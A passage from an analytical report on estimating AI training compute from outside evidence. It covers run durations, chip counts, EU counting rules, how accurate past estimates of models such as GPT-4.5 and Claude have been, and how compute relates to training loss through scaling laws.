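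When nothing else is available, analysts estimate when training ended by subtracting an assumed testing period from the release date. That period varies a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. xAI released Grok 3 about six weeks after Musk announced the end of its pre-training.

### How many chips could have trained Grok 3

xAI had 200,000 chips at Colossus 1 when it released Grok 3 in February 2025, and it would be easy to assume that all of them had trained the model. The dates rule this out.

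The first 100,000 H100s came online over the weekend that ended on 2 September 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported. Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, quotes Musk's statement that pre-training was complete, which dates from early January 2025. That leaves about 123 days. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company then doubled the cluster in 92 days. If it began immediately, it finished around 3 December, a month before pre-training ended. If the second 100,000 chips all came online that day, the most that each group could have contributed is:

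first group: 100,000 chips × 123 days = 12.3 million chip-days

second group: 100,000 chips × 31 days = 3.1 million chip-days

An observer who assumed 200,000 chips for the whole period would get 24.6 million chip-days, 1.6 times the sum of the two groups and twice what the first group could supply alone. Some of the second group may have started work before December, since owners usually install chips in batches. But xAI's timeline dates the full 200,000 to February 2025, so many of the second group may have arrived too late to be used for pre-training.

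Even the 12.3 million figure may be too high. Tom's Hardware called it "entirely unclear" how many chips were running in September, and The Information reported that fewer than half were running because of constraints on power or networking equipment. Dates like these set only an upper limit on the size of a run, because the run may have started later or used fewer chips.

### How long runs last

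Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate uses 38 models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. The rate depends on the sample, and Epoch AI found a factor of only 1.2 a year among notable models of all kinds since 2010. A separate Epoch AI analysis of the causes of compute growth gave 1.53.

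Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, probably has the best-documented training run of 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pre-training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days, including interruptions. It used 512 H100s for the first nine and a half days and 1,024 for nearly all of the rest. Post-training took another nine days. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, took about 54 days at the speed its developer reported.

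For larger models, analysts usually have only an estimate of total chip time. Epoch AI estimates, based partly on vague statements from xAI, that training Grok 4, from July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. That would take 51 days on 200,000 H100s or 102 days on 100,000.

There is less evidence for 2026, because the leading developers don't publish durations. Large runs in 2024 often took up to 90 days. If that upper end has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would have reached about four months in 2025 and six months in 2026. A reasonable guess for most large pre-training runs is two to four months in 2025 and two to six months in 2026.

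### Is there an economic limit?

Epoch AI argues that very long runs are a bad investment, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. If the run starts L years before that date and keeps the technology it started with, the result is proportional to:

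L × e^(−gL)

L is the time spent training, and e^(−gL) is the penalty for starting with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computing speed per dollar improves 1.35-fold:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year

L = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

Uncertainty about the two rates widens the estimated limit to between 6.1 and 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead uses a limit of one year and projects that runs will reach it around 2029. It also mentions a version of the argument in which allowing for growing budgets lowers the limit to six months.

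Developers haven't behaved as this argument predicts. In a sample of 95 past runs, the chips were on average about two and a half years old at the time of training, and there was no sign that developers gave up training time to get better chips. New chips arrive every year or two, so waiting a few months often gains nothing. A developer can also keep using its chips after the run, or add new ones partway through.

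The longest run in that sample lasted six months, so the limit could still be about right. Competition may explain the limit better than hardware progress does, because a company that trains for a year risks losing customers to rivals who release sooner.

### What to include in the total

Better measurement can't settle what counts as part of a training run, because that is a question of definition. An observer who knew every date and every chip would still have to decide which computation to include in the total.

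Omitting post-training, including reinforcement learning, used to have little effect on estimates of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so leaving out post-training lowered the total by about 1%. The effect is much larger for some newer models. *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, Cursor's coding model, went into Cursor's own post-training, so a total without it would be too low by a factor of 6.7.

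The remaining 15% came from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that Cursor used as the base. Leaving out the base would understate Composer 2.5's total by a factor of only 1.2, but the factor is much larger when the later training is short. After releasing Olmo 3, its developers continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1. That took about 4,700 chip-days, on top of roughly 52,000 for the original model. Counting only the new work would understate Olmo 3.1's total by a factor of about 12.

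Crashes and restarts have a smaller effect. At the training speed that Ettinger and colleagues report, the main part of Olmo 3's pre-training should have taken about 32,500 chip-days. Because of crashes and other problems, it took about 40,700, or 1.25 times as many. Chip-days include this lost time, but a total based on the number of tokens doesn't. The utilization range for the hypothetical site already allows for such losses, so subtracting them again would count them twice. Including abandoned experiments would change the total far more. OpenAI's final runs accounted for about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, so counting all R&D would multiply the total by about ten.

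Training on synthetic data also requires compute to generate the data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a developer generates samples with a model the same size as the one being trained and keeps one in ten. Each token kept then takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. If all the training data is synthetic, including generation makes the total compute 4.3 times as large.

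In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. The smallest student has 1.5 billion parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP for training a language model of that size on 18 trillion tokens. Writing the examples added well under 1% to that, even if each was 10,000 tokens long. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so counting the teacher's training would make the student's total about 25 times as large.

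### When one base model has many releases

Some models have no clear final run. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 came out about two months apart and started from the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5. A developer can keep updating one base model this way as long as it remains competitive, so the end date depends on which release the observer has in mind.

The number of chips can also change during training. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 lengthened the whole process by more than a third but added only about 9% to the chip time. An observer who multiplied the longer duration by the original 1,024 chips would overestimate the chip time by a factor of almost 1.4.

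Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say where a run took place. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one group of chips that generates attempts at coding tasks and a separate group that updates the model. The first group sends its attempts to the second and receives new parameters. Neither transfer needs connections as fast as those used in pre-training. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly a terabyte at 8 bits each. A long-distance link running at 100 gigabits per second could send a full copy in about a minute and a half.

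The chips used to generate attempts could therefore be in another city, or spread over several. They do much the same work as chips used to answer customers' questions, so an outside observer would have trouble telling the two apart.

### Training at several sites

Developers also split pre-training between data centers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters and that Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simplest arrangement, each site processes different text, and the sites combine their adjustments to the parameters before the next step. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has said that Google can do this between metropolitan areas.

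Training across several sites weakens the best inference an observer can draw from a single building. If a run stays at one site, the site's full speed multiplied by the time available is an upper limit on the model's training compute. If the run uses three equal sites, an observer who knows of only one will underestimate the compute by a factor of three, even if every other number is right. The site's opening date doesn't limit when the run began either, because the developer may have started it elsewhere.

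A training run's total compute is the sum over all the sites that took part, each with its own chips, utilization, duration and share of capacity devoted to the run. Calculating it requires knowing which sites those were, and satellite images don't show that.

### How European law draws the boundary

A law with a compute threshold needs a rule for which compute to count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers of models that may pose systemic risk should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table compares the guidelines with the examples above.

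| Part of the total | Effect of including it | Under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training (Composer 2.5) | × 6.7 | Counted |
| Reused base model (Olmo 3.1) | × 12 | Counted |
| Time lost to crashes and other problems (Olmo 3) | × 1.25 | Not mentioned |
| Experiments and other R&D (OpenAI, 2024) | × 10 | Mostly excluded |
| Writing synthetic data (hypothetical case) | × 4.3 | Counted unless the data is public |
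| Training the teacher (smallest DeepSeek student) | × 25 | Excluded |

Developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic samples that they later threw away. If they merge two models, they must count the training of both. They can leave out safety tests, the training of reward models (which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) and recalculations done to save memory. Each operation counts the same, whatever its number format.

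Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same developer does to it afterward, including continual updates, counts as part of the same model. A model can therefore cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after its release, so developers have to keep monitoring its total compute.

These rules are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. They also suit regulation better than forecasting. Much of a student model's ability can come from a teacher model whose compute is left out of the legal total, so two models with the same legal total may differ greatly in capability. Other sources use different rules. Epoch AI's database, for example, includes reused base models in training compute but has a separate column for fine-tuning. Comparing an estimate with a legal limit or a published figure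 is reliable only if both count the same things.

### The range for the hypothetical site

A reasonable illustrative 90% range for the length of a pre-training run at the 239 MW site is 1.5 to 6 months. The lower end is close to the 47 days for Olmo 3 and the 54 days for DeepSeek-V3, but both runs used far fewer chips than the site holds, and frontier runs tend to last longer. The upper end is about the length that the trend implies for the longest runs in 2026, and is close to the low end of Epoch AI's range for the economic limit.

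The range runs from 1.5 to 6 months, a factor of 2 on either side of its logarithmic midpoint of three months. Its standard deviation is 0.18, compared with 0.14 for utilization and 0.38 for the run's share of the site. The range doesn't cover long periods of reinforcement learning or work at other sites.

Known dates can narrow the range of possible training durations. If the site opened five months before the model's release and testing took at least one month, a run that took place only there can't have lasted more than four months. Knowing what share of the site's chips the run used would also help, because a run of a given size takes longer on fewer chips. An observer who underestimates the share may therefore overestimate the duration, and the two errors would partly cancel when estimating the run's total compute.

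## How accurate outside estimates of training compute have been

The best way to test an estimate of training compute is to compare it with what the developer later discloses. Few developers disclose enough for this, so few estimates have been tested. Most of those started from better evidence than a data center's power, such as leaked chip counts or a published model size.

### Three methods

Outsiders can work from the hardware, from the size of the model and its training data, or from the model's test scores.

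The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilization. Analysts used it for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic:

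25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

My estimate equals Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP because I chose 33% utilization to match it. Any utilization from 30 to 50% would be reasonable, which gives a range of 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the leak is accurate. OpenAI has never confirmed the leak.

Inflection, a rival developer, provided a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 when it said it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Inflection had reported for a weaker predecessor. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate. But Inflection was an outsider too, and may have relied on the same leaks.

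The counting method multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Meta published both inputs for its largest Llama 3.1 model:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ parameters × 15.6 × 10¹² tokens = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI prefers this method when the inputs are available, because it doesn't require guessing utilization. The factor of six is a shortcut that works less well for small models. For the original transformer, a 2017 translation model with 213 million parameters, counting operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from parameters that form lookup tables for words and need almost no arithmetic.

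The hardware and counting methods agree well when the developer has disclosed the inputs. Counting gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. The hardware method gives 3.8 × 10²⁴, about 15% more, if an analyst knows only that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips for about 54 days and guesses 40% utilization.

The benchmark method estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch AI plots the scores of models with known compute against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median across the tests. Suppose the curve for one test passes through 60% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 80% at 10²⁵. A model that scored 85% would get an estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁵, and one that scored 90% would get 6.7 × 10²⁵. The estimate triples over those five points because the curve flattens near the top.

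Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each model out of the fit used to estimate its compute. For the last three rows of the table, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
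| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

Outside estimates of training compute have been off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The standard deviation of the error is about 0.36 in base-10 logarithms, which would put 90% of estimates within a factor of about 4 of the actual value. Conditions were favorable because the fit included models from the same period.

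### Why benchmark estimates can't predict capability

If an analyst estimates a model's compute from its test scores and then uses that estimate to predict its capability, the reasoning is circular. The prediction will look accurate because it was derived from the scores. Checking it against a different test helps only a little, because a model that does unusually well on one test usually does well on others too.

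The benchmark method also hides differences in skill between developers. If a company gets unusually good results from 10²⁵ FLOP, the method may put its compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount a developer of ordinary skill would need for those results. Epoch AI therefore labels these estimates in its database and advises users to exclude them from any study of how scores depend on compute.

Once a model is public, someone studying a data center can still use the benchmark method to check a physical estimate, but the method doesn't work for every model. Epoch AI didn't apply it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much more computing while they answer. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, because later models need less compute to reach the same score, so the estimate would have been too high.

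### How confident Epoch AI is

Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates as "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (10) or "speculative" (31), depending on which inputs the analysts had to guess. For example, they know that the medical model MedBERT trained for a week on one V100 chip, but not which number format it used. The format could change the estimate by a factor of four, so they grade it only "likely".

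In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The list's labels, "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative", seem to correspond to the three grades.

| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All others | 9 | 5 | 0 |

None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate, and all ten speculative entries come from these companies. Eight of those ten have no numerical estimate, only a judgment that the model probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it couldn't rule out that they exceeded it.

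The grades are also somewhat uncertain. GPT-4 is "low-precision" in the list, but Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a "speculative" estimate. An error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction would put GPT-4's training compute anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far too wide a range if the leaked chip count is even roughly right.

### Estimates tested by disclosures

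I know of very few cases where an outsider published an estimate of a frontier model's training compute and the developer later released evidence to check it against. Developers of open models, such as Meta and DeepSeek, usually publish the figures needed to calculate compute when they release the model, so there is no earlier estimate to test.

Most of the exceptions come from Anthropic. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. According to a correction quoted by Willison, Anthropic then told him that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 to $50 million, training took roughly 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

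Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar training cost for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is at the top of the range that cost implies.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had taken far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

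Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of frontier models' compute, replied to that post by revising his own guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had put their pre-training at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based partly on what Anthropic charges customers and an assumed profit margin. His old and new assumptions, put into the counting formula, give:

old: 6 × 650 × 10⁹ parameters × 78 × 10¹² tokens = 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

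new: 6 × 450 × 10⁹ parameters × 27 × 10¹² tokens = 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The parameter counts include only active parameters. Nesov assumes that developers train on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, which he lowered from 120 to 60. Under this assumption, a smaller model is also trained on less data, so an error in the parameter count affects the compute estimate twice, through both the parameter count and the token count. The counting method loses its main advantage when both inputs are guesses.

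| Model | Outside estimate | Date | What the developer's statement implies | Estimate ÷ implied figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | By mid-2025 | 1.4–3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0–2.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10²⁶ | Early 2025 | 1.4–3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3–7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 3 × 10²⁶ | By 2026 | Probably under 10²⁶ | Probably over 3 |

The last row is the weakest, because McCandlish said "most" models and the reports don't name them. Nesov thinks these versions of Opus are probably among the models McCandlish meant.

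Stock-market filings can be used to test estimates indirectly. Epoch AI lists GLM-4-Plus, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) released in August 2024, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate based on benchmark scores. At $2.6 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the cost used earlier for Chinese developers, training it would have cost about $94 million. But Z.ai's filing covers the 12 months from mid-2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only about $27 million of the spending it reports to final training runs. The company is unlikely to have spent $94 million on a single model just before that. The compute estimate is therefore probably several times too high, although the filing leaves out computing on hardware that Z.ai owns.

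Estimates of training compute that start from the facility can be far off, as with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. An observer who assumed that Meta trained the model on its whole cluster of 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization would have calculated 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate, based on the model's size and training data, is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth as much. Most of the error comes from the number of chips, because Meta used only 32,000.

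### GPT-4.5, Grok and GPT-5

For other models, outsiders have revised their estimates or published conflicting ones, and the developers have not confirmed any of them. When an estimate is revised, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and the newer one may be wrong too.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Later that year, to estimate OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company had trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The number of chips came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, so this is one of the few estimates for a frontier model that began with a building. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 63,000 chips and 122 days:

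63,000 × 122 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This estimate is four times the figure in the list. The smallest cluster and shortest duration still give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same utilization. Epoch AI also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which it estimated cost about $490 million to train. But at $2 per H100-hour, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost only about $90 million.

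The lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, appears to come from benchmark scores, which would explain the gap. The benchmark method underestimates compute for a model that uses a lot of it but gets modest scores, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Anyone who used the lower figure to judge OpenAI's efficiency would have missed how much compute the model used for its scores. I think the hardware estimate is more likely to be right, although OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters and the Arizona site may not have held all the chips.

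The "high-precision" estimate for Grok 3, released in February 2025, is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 1 could have supplied 12.3 to 15.4 million chip-days, so xAI would have needed 35 to 44% utilization to reach that total, with every chip working from the day it came online. That is possible, but the true figure is more likely to be below the estimate than above it. A factor-of-3 margin allows for a true figure as low as 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

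Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4's training compute differ somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, which gives 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization. Elsewhere it gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require the chips to average 57% of their peak 16-bit speed. Some people have claimed that xAI did a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the publication Transformer calls dubious. A run that size would have been impossible in 16-bit arithmetic with 246 million H100-hours, even at full speed.

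The largest error came from extrapolating a trend. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, which implied about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. In September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI concluded that it had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

Epoch AI didn't publish a number for GPT-5, but it estimated that the new post-training methods could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A tenth of 2.6 × 10²⁶ is about 3 × 10²⁵, which would make the trend too high by a factor of more than 30. This is only a rough guide to GPT-5's training compute, but even if GPT-5 had used as much as GPT-4.5, the trend would have been too high by a factor of four.

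Counting chips would have given some reason to doubt that OpenAI could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in early 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would need about 800,000 H100s running for months. By his estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year, and it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments.

### Models from 2026

One estimate from spring 2026 puts Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's strongest model, at about 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that Anthropic used 300 MW of computing equipment for three months. That much power would run about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, with a peak 8-bit speed of roughly 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s either way. At 40% utilization:

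4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 91 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The arithmetic is correct, and 1,500 watts per H100 is close to Epoch AI's figure of 1,453. The weak assumption is 40% utilization, which is typical relative to 16-bit peak speed, but the calculation uses the 8-bit peak. The 15 to 35% utilization I used for the hypothetical site gives 4.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷.

The 300 MW figure is also an assumption. It is about a sixth of the computing capacity Anthropic is thought to have had at the end of 2025, which is plausible for a large training run, but no public evidence shows that Mythos was trained on that much hardware.

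McCandlish's statement doesn't settle the matter, since Mythos could be one of the exceptions. After reading it, Nesov used 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5.0, the generally available version of Mythos. He also lowered his forecast for Anthropic's next, larger model from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 50 million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018. If that is right, You's forecast of 2027 for the next run of 10²⁷ operations was slightly too late.

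Many other 2026 models have no reliable public estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Anthropic's statement makes the lower part of that range more likely. It also means that a site the size of the hypothetical one could quickly supply the compute for many frontier models, since it would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine days using every chip.

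### Are the stated ranges about right?

The table collects the revised and conflicting estimates. None of the later figures is a confirmed value.

| Model | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Earlier ÷ later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (mid-2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ (late 2025) | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (mid-2025) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ (late 2025) | 0.25 |
| Grok 4 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ (mid-2026) | 0.7 |
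| GPT-5 | 10²⁷ (trend) | About 3 × 10²⁵ (from late-2025 estimates) | Over 30 |
| Claude Mythos or Fable | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (spring 2026) | 3 × 10²⁶ (December 2026) | 4 |

The later GPT-4o figure is the midpoint of Epoch AI's range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵.

Epoch AI's "low-precision" estimates have been reasonably accurate. Five of them can be checked against some later evidence: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus. None appears to be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the 90% ranges were accurate, half the errors should be smaller than a factor of 2.6, and three of the five probably are.

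But five cases are too few to show much about accuracy. If the 90% ranges were accurate, all five cases would fall inside them 59% of the time, and this would still happen 17% of the time if the ranges captured only 70% of cases. Several of the five are checked against another outside estimate, which may share the same mistakes. The "speculative" grade is nearly impossible to test because most entries with that grade have no number.

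The least accurate estimates were single figures given without a range. Most were too high, often because they assumed that a developer would use more of its chips, or follow the old trend more closely, than it did. Estimates that start from a data center's full capacity are prone to the same error.

Outside estimates are probably less accurate than they appear, because outsiders can check them only when a developer discloses something. In 2023, Epoch AI had training compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. Its data also leave out models that developers never announce. Disclosures can also remove past errors from the data. For example, Epoch AI's current figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on a correction from Anthropic.

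Companies also choose which mistakes to correct. Both times Anthropic corrected an outside estimate, it said the estimate was too high, and a developer may have less reason to correct one that is too low. The owner of the hypothetical site hasn't even disclosed which chips are inside, so an estimate for a model trained there would probably be less accurate than the ones in this record.

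## From training compute to training loss

An observer who knew a model's training compute exactly would still have to work out how capable the model is. The usual intermediate step is to estimate training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. An average loss of 1.8 per token means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−1.8), or about 17%.

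A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The original fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

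### Splitting compute between parameters and text

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute C, a larger model has to train on less text. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the text by 1%. The second term then falls by about α percent and the third rises by about β percent. Loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best split:

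N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (C/6)^(α/(α+β)) ÷ G

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the original constants, G is 1.30 and the two exponents are 0.456 and 0.544, so model size and text should grow at similar rates. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text and did better on a wide range of tests.

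For the hypothetical 239 MW site, the central estimates so far multiply out to:

5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.23 utilization × 0.21 of the site × 3 months = 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The best split of that compute, and the loss it leads to, are:

N = 1.30 × (3.5 × 10²⁵)^0.4565 = 5.96 × 10¹¹ parameters

D = 3.5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (5.96 × 10¹¹) = 5.9 × 10¹³ tokens

loss = 1.6934 + 0.0412 + 0.0491 = 1.7837

The table repeats the calculation with about one-sixth and about six times the compute, to roughly account for the uncertainty in the estimate.

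| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.26 | 22 | 1.813 | 0.119 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.60 | 59 | 1.784 | 0.090 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 | 152 | 1.762 | 0.069 |

### Why the losses look so similar

Compute rises 34-fold in the table, but loss falls by less than 3%. It would be a mistake to conclude that uncertainty about compute hardly matters. Most of the loss is the floor, which no amount of compute can remove. The part above the floor falls by 42%. At the best split, it follows a simple rule:

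loss above E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.155) with the original constants

Near 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 0.01 difference in loss corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. An observer who is unsure of the compute by a factor of six is just as unsure after converting it to loss, although the uncertainty looks smaller because the scale has changed.

Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in ability. The formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla, a gap about as wide as the whole range in the table. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold.

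Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, argue on theoretical grounds that a model's distance from the floor matters because the closer the model gets, the more text a judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. Halving the distance doubles the amount. By their reasoning, an ideal judge would need about 15 tokens of human text to be 90% sure that it didn't come from the model in the first row, and about 26 for the model in the last row. People are much worse judges. If they need 50 times as much text, they would need about 740 and 1,280 tokens. A model that could pass for an expert over a long enough text would presumably have much of the expert's ability, though a model can also be very capable without resembling a person.

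Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of formula. They argue that as loss approaches its floor, developers with enormous budgets will have little advantage over those with small ones. But they concede that tiny differences in loss may correspond to large differences in capability. For example, few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

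### How far to trust the constants

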